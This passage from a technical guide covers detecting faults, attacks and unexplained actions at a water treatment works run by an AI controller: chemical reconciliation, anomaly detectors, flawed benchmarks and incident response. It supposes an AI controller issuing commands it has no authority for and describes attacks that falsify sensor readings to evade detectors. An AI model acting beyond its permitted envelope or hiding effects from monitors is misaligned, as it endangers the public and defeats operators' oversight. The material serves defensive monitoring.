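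These comparisons work only if the records are independent. An hours counter in the PLC's program is not independent, because anyone who can alter the program can also alter the counter, so a counter wired to the motor is better. The AI controller should not make the comparisons or be able to write to the recorder.

CISA also suggests that staff learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. The overdose at Sandy ended because someone heard the pump.

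### Six missing litres

Suppose the AI controller is switched off for a day and the PLC holds the chlorine residual at 0.8 mg/L, a setpoint an operator chose. The works treats 2,400 cubic metres of water that day. The log shows 20 litres of chlorine solution used, but the tank has fallen by 26 litres, measured to within 1 litre.

missing solution = 26 − 20 = 6 litres (5 to 7 with the measuring error)

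chlorine in it = 6 × 120 g/L = 720 g

if released in one hour = 720 ÷ 100 m³ = 7.2 mg/L extra

if spread over the day = 720 ÷ 2,400 m³ = 0.3 mg/L extra

The tank level alone cannot show whether the six litres raised an hour's water far above the upper critical limit of 4 mg/L or added a small extra dose that nobody would notice.

Other records narrow down where the chlorine entered. An extra 7.2 mg/L ahead of the analysers would have exceeded their range and shut down the works. If its cap was working, the dosing pump could not have raised the dose that far. It would have delivered 3.3 litres an hour, including 0.83 for the normal dose, so an extra six litres would have taken almost two and a half hours. The residual would have stayed near 3.8 mg/L for that time, and a detailed record would show it. If the chlorine entered after the analysers, a sample from the storage tank may reveal it,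 since 720 grams mixed into 800 cubic metres raises the concentration by up to 0.9 mg/L.

A steady addition is harder to detect because the PLC compensates for it. The logged 20 litres amount to an average dose of 1 mg/L, so with a residual of 0.8 mg/L the water seems to have used only 0.2 mg/L, compared with its normal 0.5. Either the river was unusually clean, or the water used its normal 0.5 mg/L and another 0.3 mg/L came from unlogged solution. Staff can check which by adding a known dose of chlorine to a sample of that day's untreated water and measuring how much disappears.

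Most of the likely causes are innocent:

| Possible cause | How it could account for six litres | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pump calibration | Each stroke delivers 30% more than the log assumes | Time the pump as it fills a measuring cylinder |
| Different hours | Staff read the tank 31 hours apart, not 24; seven extra hours use about six litres | Compare the times of the readings with the log |
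| Leak | Solution drips from a joint into the tray under the tank | Look in the tray |
| Maintenance | A worker flushed the dosing line | Ask staff and read the maintenance record |
| Manual dosing | Someone ran the pump by hand | Check the record of pump modes and the motor's hours counter |
| Faulty level sensor | The tank did not really fall by 26 litres | Measure the depth with a dipstick |

A weaker solution would not explain the gap, because the pump would have to run faster to hold the residual and the log would include the extra litres.

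Staff test the water first, because people may be drinking it. They can then check the tray, the dipstick and the times of the readings in a few minutes. A cause explains the discrepancy only if it accounts for roughly the whole amount, so a damp tray does not explain six litres. If none of the innocent causes fits, staff can go through the network recorder and the PLC program for that day. A command from the AI controller would be serious even if the dose was harmless, because the controller was switched off and had no authority to act.

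Repeating the comparison over a longer period reveals slow losses. A leak of 0.1 litres a day is far below the measuring error, but after 30 days it adds up to 3 litres. The error in the total is still about 1 litre, as long as staff account for deliveries accurately.

Short actions can go undetected. One litre released in ten minutes adds the same 7.2 mg/L to the passing water, but a litre is within the measuring error. Underdosing is even harder to find this way. If the dosing pump stops for an hour while the log records it as running, 100 cubic metres of water go out without chlorine, and the tank ends the day only 0.83 litres fuller than expected. Only the analysers or the motor's hours counter would show the stoppage.

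## Detecting abnormal behaviour from process data

Readings of flow, level, pressure and chlorine arrive every few seconds, so software can check them continuously and raise an alarm within minutes. Checking the chlorine tank against the log once a day can miss a litre released in ten minutes. An anomaly detector shows only that the plant is behaving unusually, so staff still have to find out whether the behaviour is harmful and whether anyone authorised it.

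### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector compares one reading with fixed limits, such as the critical limits of 0.6 and 4 mg/L for the chlorine residual at the example works. It needs no model, and operators know why it went off. But it misses any fault that leaves the reading between the limits, and it fails if its sensor fails. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested a limit alarm on data from a working facility that circulates sodium. It gave no false alarms, but it typically flagged only 11% of the disturbed readings even at the most severe of four disturbance levels.

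A physical invariant is a relationship that holds whenever the plant is working properly, such as zero flow through a pump that is off. At the example works, the chlorine dose minus the chlorine residual should equal the chlorine that the water used up, normally 0.3 to 1 mg/L. This check exposes an analyser that reads 0.5 mg/L too high, which no limit on the chlorine reading would catch. The PLC cuts the dose to 1 mg/L and the screen still shows a residual of 1 mg/L, so the water appears to have used up no chlorine, which is implausible for river water.

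An analyser error of 0.1 mg/L would pass the same check, because it implies chlorine use of 0.4 mg/L. Invariants must also suit the process. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), which tests detectors on water data, notes that the usual balance of water in and water out does not apply to heating loops.

A model can also predict what a sensor should read, and a detector can then add up the errors in the prediction over time. Engineers call each error a residual. This has nothing to do with chlorine, so "residual" alone means the prediction error below, and "chlorine residual" keeps its full name. The running total is a cumulative sum:

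S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − d)

Here r(t) is the residual at step t, and d is an allowance for ordinary measurement error. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the works has a small tank with a floor area of 50 square metres. The meters show 100 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 90 flowing out, so the level should rise by 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 metres an hour. Instead it falls by 0.1. The level is therefore 0.3 metres an hour out, or 0.025 metres in each five-minute step. If d is 0.01 metres and h is 0.06 metres, each step adds 0.015 metres to the sum:

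| Minutes since the fault began | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (m) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| S (m) | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.075 |

The sum reaches the threshold at 20 minutes but does not exceed it until the fifth step, at 25 minutes, when the alarm goes off. If the cause is a leak, the tank is losing 15 cubic metres an hour and has lost about 6 by then. An alarm set at a fixed tank level might take hours to go off, depending on how full the tank was.

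The allowance stops ordinary errors of 0.005 metres per step from adding up to a false alarm, which would otherwise happen in 65 minutes. But it also means that a leak of up to 6 cubic metres an hour never triggers the alarm, because it changes the level by no more than 0.01 metres in five minutes. A second sum with hourly steps would catch some of these leaks, since a leak of 5 cubic metres an hour lowers the level by 0.1 metres in that time. However, meter errors also add up over the hour, and an error of 1% in each flow meter could explain nearly 0.04 metres of the difference.

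Learned detectors take their definition of normal from past data. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal patterns well, so a large reconstruction error suggests something unusual. A forecasting network predicts the next readings from recent ones, and a large prediction error also suggests something unusual. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, summarises the readings as a few combinations of those that usually vary together and flags readings that don't fit.

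A learned detector doesn't need engineers to write down the physics, and it may pick up relationships that none of them thought of. But it needs a long record of normal operation. It may also flag the first flood it encounters as a fault, or miss a fault because the same fault was present in its training data.

| Detector | Inputs | Example at the works | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | One reading and its limits | Chlorine residual below 0.6 mg/L | Faults inside the limits; a faulty sensor |
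| Physical invariants | Several readings and a known relationship | Dose and chlorine reading imply no chlorine use | Small errors; false readings that still agree with each other |
| Model residuals with a cumulative sum | A process model and live readings | Tank level falls when it should rise | Faults smaller than the allowance; an outdated model |
| Learned detectors | A long record of normal readings | Unusual combination of flow, level and pump speed | Small faults hidden by large normal changes; faults in the training data |

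It makes sense to combine detectors that measure different things. Blakely tested a detector that measures only how fast readings change. It could not distinguish a constant offset from normal operation, because an offset leaves the differences between consecutive readings the same. Other detectors easily detected those offsets. Anyone who knows how a detector works may be able to evade it, so a detector cannot replace the interlocks and the separate safety system.

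### The standard tests on water systems

Most research on detectors for water systems uses three sets of data, all containing attacks that researchers staged or simulated. BATADAL was a 2017 competition. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes its model, C-Town, a computer simulation based on a real medium-sized pipe network. SWaT is a small but complete treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) reports that it produces 5 gallons of filtered water a minute. WADI is a distribution network at the same university, described in SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*. The shares of abnormal time for SWaT and WADI come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026).

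| | BATADAL | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Simulated network with 7 tanks and 11 pumps | Real six-stage treatment plant, scaled down | Real distribution network, scaled down |
| Signals | 43, once an hour | 51, once a second | 123, once a second |
| Normal data | 365 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| Attack data | About 6 months, then 3 months for the final test | 4 days | 2 days |
| Attacks | 7, then 7 more in the final test | 36 | 15 |
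| Abnormal share of test data | 19% | 12% | 6% |

Seven teams entered BATADAL. The winners flagged 388 of the 407 attack hours in the final test and raised false alarms in only 5 hours. Another team flagged 349 attack hours but raised false alarms in 541 hours. The competition's scoring heavily rewarded quick detection. The last-placed team found three of the seven attacks and scored 0.534, below the 0.75 that a program declaring an attack every hour would have scored.

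The BATADAL winners used a hydraulic simulation to predict the readings and compared them with the actual readings. The organisers had given every team the same network model used to generate the data, and water demand was very regular. Taormina and colleagues warn that a real utility may not have such a good model. The data also contain no water-quality problems, so BATADAL gives no direct evidence about detecting a wrong chlorine dose.

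More recent work usually reports precision, recall and F1, which combines the two. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of abnormal readings that the detector flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) retests several detectors on the BATADAL data, hour by hour. In the paper's own method, a language-model agent writes the detector by reading a description of the network, proposing physical relationships and testing each one on normal data. The finished detector is a fixed set of about twenty formulas that runs without the language model, so an engineer can read it and object to it before the plant uses it.

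The table compares the new results with those of two 2018 teams, calculated here from the hours they flagged.

| Detector on the final BATADAL test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical formulas written with Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 0.885 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| PCA (2026) | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.504 |
| Autoencoder (2026) | 0.880 | 0.329 | 0.478 |
| Forecasting network (2026) | 0.885 | 0.191 | 0.311 |
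| Hydraulic simulation, competition winner (2018) | 0.987 | 0.953 | 0.970 |
| PCA, third place (2018) | 0.986 | 0.838 | 0.906 |

The learned detectors usually caught the start of an attack but then stopped detecting it. In most of the attacks, the attacker falsified the readings sent to SCADA to hide the effects. In four such attacks, no learned or statistical detector kept its alarm on for more than 36% of the time, while the physical formulas kept theirs on for 82% to 99%. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues explain that daily demand and pump switching cause most of the variation in a water network. A moderate error in a falsified reading is small compared with that variation, but large compared with the normal variation in, say, the pressure difference across one pump.

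This advantage may be smaller than it appears, because a PCA method scored 0.906 in 2018 but 0.504 in 2026. The 2018 teams had examples of some attacks, and they reported a start and end time for each attack instead of judging each hour separately. The 2026 detectors trained only on normal data and shared one rule for setting the threshold. With more tuning, a conventional detector might do much better than it did in this comparison. The agent also needed real data, and its F1 dropped by 0.28 when it had to write the formulas from the description alone.

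Scores on the two physical testbeds are lower. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI for its own method. The WADI score was the highest of the methods it compared. Three of the 15 WADI attacks changed readings by less than the ordinary noise, so a detector trained only on normal data has little chance of finding them.

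### Flawed labels and shifting data

A score depends on labels that mark each reading as normal or abnormal, and the labels in all three sets have problems. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks on SWaT, but *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the page of its owner, SUTD, gives 41 for the same four days. The original paper describes attacks of up to an hour, but *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found one that lasted 598 minutes and another whose start and end times matched nothing in the official list. SUTD corrected the WADI attack dates in 2019 and removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable.

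A detector can be scored unfairly even when the recorded attack times are correct. In one SWaT attack, someone falsified a tank level reading for 12 minutes, and the plant took nearly two hours to settle. If the label ends when the attack does, alarms that the detector correctly raises during the recovery count as false.

The six-month BATADAL training set contains 492 attack hours, but the organisers deliberately labelled only 219 of them, to imitate an investigation that has found part of the damage. A researcher who relies on these labels alone will count more than half the attack hours as normal.

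Another common problem is that normal operation changes between the training and test data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* leaves SWaT's chemical analysers out of its training because their baselines shift by as much as 18 standard deviations between records. This matters for the example works, where the chemical analyser is the most important sensor, because results that exclude such analysers provide little evidence about detecting a wrong dose.

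*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) reports that one WADI channel stayed at zero for all 14 normal days and that another was recalibrated between the normal and attack recordings. A detector may flag the recalibrated sensor and so score well or badly for reasons unrelated to the attacks. The seven days of normal SWaT data include no change of season. Likewise, a detector trained on one dry week in June at the works would have no example of a storm.

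Poorly chosen training data can also make detectors look better than they are. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) describes industrial detectors with reported scores above 99%, then tests learned detectors on attacks deliberately left out of their training and finds that they do not generalise well enough to catch those attacks. This matters at a waterworks because the next serious fault may differ from earlier ones.

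### How a random alarm can score 0.96

Many published F1 scores use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. This is reasonable in that an operator may need only one alarm per event. However, a detector that flags one reading by chance gets full credit for the whole attack, while false alarms are still counted one reading at a time.

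SWaT's four attack days contain about 450,000 readings, of which 54,600 belong to attacks. Suppose a program ignores the sensors and raises an alarm in a random 1% of seconds. An attack of ten minutes contains 600 seconds, so the chance that at least one random alarm lands in it is 99.8%. Nearly every attack therefore counts as fully detected, and the program has only about 3,950 false alarms:

adjusted precision ≈ 54,600 ÷ (54,600 + 3,950) = 93%

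adjusted F1 ≈ 0.96

Without the adjustment, the same program has a precision of 12%, a recall of 1% and an F1 of about 0.02.

The 598-minute attack makes this worse because it accounts for about two-thirds of the attack time in the set. A detector that raised a single one-second alarm during that attack, and no other alarm in four days, would have an adjusted F1 of 0.79.

*Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that random anomaly scores beat the leading methods on most benchmarks under point adjustment and came last without it. Point-adjusted results from older papers are therefore poor evidence that a detector works.

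One of several replacements gives credit for the whole attack only if the detector flags a minimum share of it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) also describes a version that requires an alarm within a set time from the start. A time limit suits the example works, where underdosed water takes 20 minutes to get from the analyser to the first house, so an alarm after 25 minutes is too late.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors could still fool the newer measures. None of the measures failed in a single honest run. But scores on some rose steeply when the tester ran many random detectors and reported only the best, and one measure became easy to fool after three tries. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which measure it used and how many versions of its detector it tested.

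Detectors may also be scored on different units of data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scores some detectors on individual SWaT readings and another on windows of time, where a window counts as abnormal if it contains even one attack reading. It warns that such results are not directly comparable, even though both are F1 scores on the same dataset.

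### What happens at real plants

Blakely compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on records from the sodium facility, with the same kinds of artificial disturbance in both. The comparison limited each detector to false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal readings. A detector that decides every 30 seconds could therefore raise about three false alarms a day, compared with about 29 under a 1% limit.

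On the simulator, the best conventional statistical detectors flagged nearly every disturbed reading in six of seven disturbances. On records from the real plant, they did so in seven of nine, but their detection rate for an artificial flow oscillation fell from 100% on the simulator to 6%. The neural networks flagged at least 89% of disturbed readings in two disturbances on the simulator, and more than 10% in only four on the real plant. No detector caught old readings replayed in place of new ones, either on the simulator or on the real plant.

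The two plants differ in more ways than one being real and the other simulated, so comparing them cannot show what caused the drop. The sodium facility also ran almost entirely at a steady state. Blakely expects learned detectors to do better at plants that often start up, shut down or change operating mode, and a waterworks on a flood-prone river may be more like those plants than the sodium facility was. Still, Blakely's results are a good reason to try PCA before a neural network.

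*From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a detector used at electricity plants, where unfamiliar conditions caused most of the false alarms. The main complaint before its introduction was the number of alarms, and staff preferred a daily report that ranked the worst deviations. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) found that many models flagged planned reactor shutdowns as anomalies, while few caught isolated real anomalies. A waterworks could avoid false alarms from planned maintenance by entering the work in a calendar that the detector can read.

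Neither field study took place at a waterworks, and none of the water tests above involved an AI-controlled plant. They tested detectors, mostly on conventional plants with staged attacks.

### Why most alarms may be false

Faults are rare at a real plant, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. A year contains 525,600 one-minute windows. Suppose 300 of them are abnormal at the example works and the detector flags 90% of those, or 270. The number of false alarms depends on the other 525,300:

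| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 270 | 525 | 270 ÷ 795 = 34% |
| 1% | 270 | 5,253 | 270 ÷ 5,523 = 5% |

On SWaT, where 12% of the test readings are abnormal, the same detector would have a precision of 99% at the lower rate and 93% at the higher one. Its precision is lower at the works only because the works has far more normal minutes that can produce false alarms. A supplier's precision figure from a benchmark therefore cannot be applied to a plant.

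Using more sensors can also raise the false-alarm rate. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) warns about separate limits on each sensor in a water network. If ten independent signals each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one goes off in a given minute is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 1%

The works would then be in the second row of the table. The paper recommends a joint statistic, which accounts for how the sensors normally vary together and has a single false-alarm rate for the whole group.

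If false alarms are independent, requiring two abnormal minutes in a row cuts their rate from one in a thousand minutes to one in a million, or about one every two years. In practice they tend to come in runs, because a blocked sample pipe or a filter wash affects many consecutive minutes. The operator can find the real rate by running the detector silently for a few months and counting the false alarms.

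At 0.1%, the 525 false windows could mean ten separate alarms a week, many times more than the one false night call a month that the works can tolerate. Most anomaly alarms would be better in a morning report, with night calls saved for the critical limits and a few well-tested invariants. The detector would still be useful for finding slow faults, but the independent shut-off, not the detector, has to stop underdosed water in 20 minutes.

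### When an AI controls the plant

An AI controller changes what counts as normal process data. For example, if the chlorine residual stays close to 1 mg/L under the PLC's ordinary control loop, a detector trained on that record may flag 0.85 mg/L as unusual, even though it may be an ordinary setting under the AI controller. The operator could retrain the detector on data from the AI controller's first months, but any recurring poor control in those months would then count as normal.

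Blakely's tests included small, infrequent setpoint changes that looked like an operator's. The best statistical detector flagged all the disturbed readings on the real plant, but that plant seldom changed state. An AI controller that can choose a new setpoint every 20 minutes makes such changes routine, so they would stand out much less.

The fixed rules of a conventional controller also help a detector. In four of five trials, the agent used by Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues wrote the controllers' switching rules into its detector. For instance, if a pump should start when the tank falls to 4 metres, a pump that is still off at 3.5 metres is clearly abnormal. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a neural network, but an engineer can check whether the setpoint stays in the operating envelope and whether the plant follows it.

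Sharing sensors is a more serious problem. If the AI controller and the detector both read the same chlorine analyser and it drifts upward, both receive readings that are too high, as would two layers of protection that shared it. The detector therefore needs at least one input that the controller does not use, such as a second analyser. The chlorine-use check described above also helps.

In the last BATADAL attack, a controller received a false tank level while SCADA showed a normal one. The controller acted on the false level, and another tank overflowed. No detector in the 2026 comparison kept its alarm on for more than 23% of that attack. An AI controller with a corrupted input would act on false values in much the same way, which is one reason to log the values that reach the model.

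An AI controller can also make a bad decision while every reading stays within its limits. During the algal bloom described earlier, the works needed a chlorine residual of 0.96 mg/L because the pH had risen, so a setpoint of 0.8 mg/L was unsafe. The pump, analyser and tank would all work normally at that setpoint. A detector that looks for unusual patterns would be unlikely to flag it, particularly if the controller often chooses 0.8 mg/L.

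An operator can check the safety goal directly by using software to calculate the minimum chlorine residual every minute from the flow, temperature and pH, and compare it with the measured residual. This calculation needs no record of normal operation, so it also works during a plant's first algal bloom.

The operator can also compare the AI's decisions with a simple rule and add up the differences. Suppose an operator's table gives 1.1 mg/L for muddy water, and the AI repeatedly sets 0.9, a difference of 0.2 mg/L. After an allowance of 0.1 is subtracted, each decision adds 0.1 to the cumulative sum. With a threshold of 0.25, the alarm comes at the third decision, when the sum reaches 0.3. If the AI decides every 20 minutes, that is 40 minutes after the first disagreement.

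This comparison will also raise alarms when the AI is right and the table is wrong. The works would have little reason to use an AI that never disagreed with the table. Each alarm therefore marks a decision for someone to review, and after a few months the operator can use the reviews to improve the table or narrow the envelope.

### Finding the faulty part

If an alarm indicates only that something is abnormal, the operator has to search the whole plant for the cause. In the tank example, the level's rate of change is 0.3 metres an hour lower than the model predicts. The cause could be a leak, an inflow meter reading too high, an outflow meter reading too low, or a drifting level sensor, and the tank balance alone cannot distinguish between them.

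Additional checks can. Suppose the works can also compare the inflow meter with the total from the filters, the outflow meter with the town's meters, and the level sensor with a second sensor:

| Cause | Tank balance | Inflow check | Outflow check | Level check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from the tank | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Faulty inflow meter | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
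| Faulty outflow meter | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Faulty level sensor | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The table assumes one fault at a time. A power cut that affects several instruments could produce a pattern that isn't in it.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues use the same principle, since each of their formulas lists the equipment it involves. In the final test, the formula that raised the alarm included the attacked component for 100% of the attacks that the Opus-designed detectors found. This fell to 71% when the agent had only anonymous signal names. An accurate, up-to-date list of what each signal measures is therefore worth having before buying any detector.

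Finding which sensor or actuator someone manipulated is harder with neural networks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, point out that learned detectors do not identify the manipulated device. Attribution methods are used to estimate afterwards which inputs caused the alarm. It was unclear how well these methods worked in practice, so Fung and colleagues adapted eight of them and tested them on more than 200 attacks in a chemical-plant simulator.

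*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) considers several popular explanation methods impractical for large water systems. These methods mostly rate each signal separately, but a fault at one pump soon affects tanks and pressures elsewhere, so the signal with the largest error may be far from the cause. An operator who follows that signal could lose time at the wrong pumping station.

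Knowing which part is abnormal doesn't show why. A pump may run at the wrong speed because of a worn bearing, a bad command or an intruder. *HydroJEV* (2026) tries to distinguish such causes automatically on the C-Town model. Its method was about as accurate as expert-written rules and took just over a second, but it caught few of the concealed attacks. The paper recommends using the method to clear harmless events and pass suspected attacks to a further check, but has not yet validated it on records from a real utility.

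### Watching for drift

Some faults develop so slowly that no single reading looks wrong. If the chlorine analyser drifts upwards by 0.01 mg/L a week, it will read 0.08 mg/L too high after eight weeks, which is too small an error to trigger the chlorine-use check.

A weekly hand sample can reveal the drift if staff track the differences. The cumulative sum works here too, but it uses the signed difference (analyser minus hand sample) instead of the absolute value, so that random errors in the hand tests partly cancel. With an allowance of 0.02 mg/L and a threshold of 0.15 mg/L, the sum stays at zero for two weeks, reaches the threshold in the seventh week and passes it in the eighth, which triggers the alarm. Staff can then clean and recalibrate the analyser before the error matters.

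The same approach applies to the AI controller, because drift may not be visible in its setpoints until the next storm. The figures below are illustrative, and the operator should choose the actual values before the controller goes into service.

| What to track each month | Investigate if | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the AI's prediction of chlorine use | The average doubles from its level in testing | The source water, or an input to the model |
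| Time outside the conditions in the training data | It rises from 2% to more than 5% | The season, the source water or town demand |
| Setpoints that the PLC blocked | There is even one | The model, its inputs or its software |
| Pump speed needed for a given dose | It rises by 10% | Pump wear or weaker chlorine solution |
| Alarms that turned out to be false | They double | The detector's model of normal operation |

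Detectors also become outdated. A formula for the pressure across a pump will be wrong after someone fits a larger pump. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues leave open how best to revise their formulas after such changes. *CANDI* (2026) proposes adapting a learned detector while it runs. This could reduce false alarms after a change in the weather, but the detector may also adapt to the analyser's drift and stop reporting it.

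It is safer to retrain the detector only on periods that staff have checked against hand samples and maintenance records. Before switching to the new version, the works can replay saved examples of known faults, including the analyser that reads 0.5 mg/L too high, to confirm that the detector still catches them. The works should avoid retraining the AI controller and the detector at the same time on the same data, because one unnoticed sensor fault could then affect both. Staff can also run the old detector alongside the new one for a month and investigate each alarm that only one of them raises.

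## Responding to an action nobody can explain

At 2:10 one night, the chlorine setpoint at the example works drops from 1.0 to 0.7 mg/L. The AI controller's log has no entry for the change. The PLC should have blocked it, because 0.7 is below the permitted range and the setpoint may move by only 0.1 mg/L every 20 minutes. The network recorder detects an unlogged command and triggers an alarm on the standby operator's phone.

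The chlorine residual is still above its critical limit of 0.6 mg/L, so the separate safety system has not stopped the supply. But the operator doesn't know what sent the command or whether another will follow. Finding out could take days, and the town needs safe water in the meantime, so most of the response has to happen before anyone knows the cause.

| Time | Step | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
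| 2:30 | Protect the public | Checks how much water is in the tank, then stops supply and dosing together |
| 2:35 | Remove the AI's authority | Disables the AI controller's account from home |
| 3:20 | Confirm with an independent measurement | Arrives, unplugs the AI computer's network cable and tests the water by hand |
| 3:40 | Run on the fallback or by hand | Restarts the works, with the dosing pump controlled from its own panel |
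| 4:15 | Preserve the evidence | Copies the logs, the PLC's program and its memory |
| Morning | Find the cause | Goes through the possible causes with an engineer |
| From 2:35 onwards | Notify | Tells the regulator, the public and the supplier what they need to act on |
| Days or weeks later | Decide on return to service | Restores the PLC's control first and the AI's much later |

### Protecting the town before knowing the cause

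If the works stops from 2:30 to 3:40, the town draws about 117 cubic metres from its tank. It has enough water for this if the tank is nearly full. If the tank is close to its fire reserve, it may be better for the operator to keep supplying water that reads 0.7 mg/L on two analysers than to let the pipes lose pressure.

A shutdown makes sense here because the PLC's limits failed. If the AI controller had only chosen an odd setpoint within its range, switching to the fallback would have been enough. The operator also has to check that the works has stopped, since a PLC that failed to enforce its limits may also fail to carry out a stop command. If the level in the town's tank doesn't start to fall within minutes, the works is still pumping.

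If bad water has already reached people, the warning has to suit the hazard. Boiling kills germs, so it helps when the water has had too little chlorine, but it does not remove lye or fluoride. At Spencer the water burned people in the shower, so the right advice was not to use it at all. Officials can choose the warning without knowing the cause. Clayton County, Georgia, issued a boil-water advisory in July 2026 after pump stations failed during the night. WSB-TV's *Water supply under attack by cybercriminals* reports that investigators only later suspected an attack.

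The operator should cut off the AI at the PLC or the network, because a stop button in the AI's own software may be affected by the same fault. A language-model agent may also have logins for the historian, the work-order system and the supplier's servers. Someone has to list these in advance, because nobody will remember them all during an incident at night. Disconnecting the AI also helps to test whether it was the source. If another unexplained setpoint arrives afterwards, that one came from somewhere else, but the absence of one proves little, because an intruder may have finished.

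The hand test should use a portable kit and water taken from beside the analysers, so that both methods measure the same water. A result of 0.7 mg/L would confirm the analysers' readings, and 0.5 mg/L would mean that both read too high. The SCADA screen is not an independent check. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and other agencies, 2026) reports that intruders changed the data on operators' displays.

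Normally the PLC's ordinary loop would take over next, but this PLC accepted a setpoint it should have rejected, so its program is suspect. The same agencies describe a US victim whose altered PLC program kept its ordinary control logic but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. They also found changes that disabled shutdowns and alarms without alerting operators. A PLC that doses normally may therefore have no working protections, so the operator is right to run the pump from its panel.

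Manual operation with one person always on site takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Running the works at its maximum of 120 cubic metres an hour would supply the town in 20 hours a day, but would still take 3.5 people. A town with two operators can keep this up for a few days and should call neighbouring utilities for help on the first day.

### Restarting a controller without losing the evidence

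Restarting the faulty controller is often a technician's first instinct and sometimes works, but it can erase the live values and the list of open connections, which may be the only evidence of what happened. If people are in danger and a restart is the fastest way to protect them, the technician should take a minute to photograph the screens and switch positions, then restart the controller.

Staff at the example works don't have to make that choice, because they can run the pump from its panel and leave the PLC untouched. A spare PLC already loaded with the approved program is better still, because staff can connect it to the plant and leave the suspect one powered but disconnected until an investigator arrives.

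Evidence can also disappear even if nobody touches the controller. If the PLC keeps its last 1,000 events and records one setpoint a minute, it will overwrite the entry from 2:10 a.m. at about 6:50 that evening. The supplier's servers may delete old logs or install a new model overnight, so the operator should ask the supplier in writing to keep the logs and stop all updates. If the controller learns in service, the most urgent task is to copy its weights, because the model that made the decision may no longer exist by morning.

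Staff should disconnect the computer running the AI from the network but leave it powered on, since its memory may hold inputs that were never logged. They should make two copies of all the data, compute a hash of each file, and record who made the copies and when.

Eventually someone has to reload the PLC, and a backup from last month won't help if the program was changed two months ago. The FBI and EPA public alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) advises checking a backup for malicious logic before using it. CISA (2026) recommends having a known clean copy ready, because intruders had locked some operators out of their controllers by changing the passwords. The safest copy is one that staff made when they last tested the limits and have kept offline since. Reinstalling software does not solve the problem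 if the intruder still has access, as the contractor at Maroochy discovered.

### Telling six causes apart

There are six main explanations for a strange action at a plant with an AI controller. In the table, "surprising decision" means a decision that the AI had authority to make.

| Possible causes | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Sensor fault or equipment fault | With a sensor fault, a hand sample disagrees with the analyser. With an equipment fault they agree, but the pump delivers the wrong amount into a measuring cylinder |
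| Sensor fault or model drift | With drift, the analyser matches the hand sample, but the model's forecasts of chlorine use are wrong |
| Sensor fault or surprising decision | Rerun the model with hand-measured values. It returns to an ordinary setpoint only if the sensor was at fault |
| Sensor fault or unauthorised AI action | Check the command against the readings the AI received. With a sensor fault, the envelope permitted it |
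| Sensor fault or intruder | Measure the analyser's current at the PLC. If it is 7.2 milliamps, for 1 mg/L, and the screen shows 0.7, something changed the value after it left the sensor |
| Equipment fault or model drift | With drift, the pump delivers exactly the commanded rate, but the rate is wrong for the water |
| Equipment fault or surprising decision | The AI's log contains a command that matches the effect only if the AI decided on it |
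| Equipment fault or unauthorised AI action | The network recorder holds a matching command from the AI computer only if the AI acted |
| Equipment fault or intruder | With an equipment fault, the PLC program matches the approved copy and the fault recurs when someone runs the pump from its panel |
| Model drift or surprising decision | With drift, forecast errors have grown for weeks. Otherwise they are steady |
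| Model drift or unauthorised AI action | A drifted model's command is poor but within the envelope |
| Model drift or intruder | With drift, errors grow slowly while the model file and PLC program keep their fingerprints |
| Surprising decision or unauthorised AI action | Compare the command with the permitted range, conditions and model version in force at that minute |
| Surprising decision or intruder | A frozen model, rerun on its saved inputs, gives the same setpoint only if the AI chose it |
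| Unauthorised AI action or intruder | The recorder and login records show whether the command came from the AI computer with nobody else logged in |

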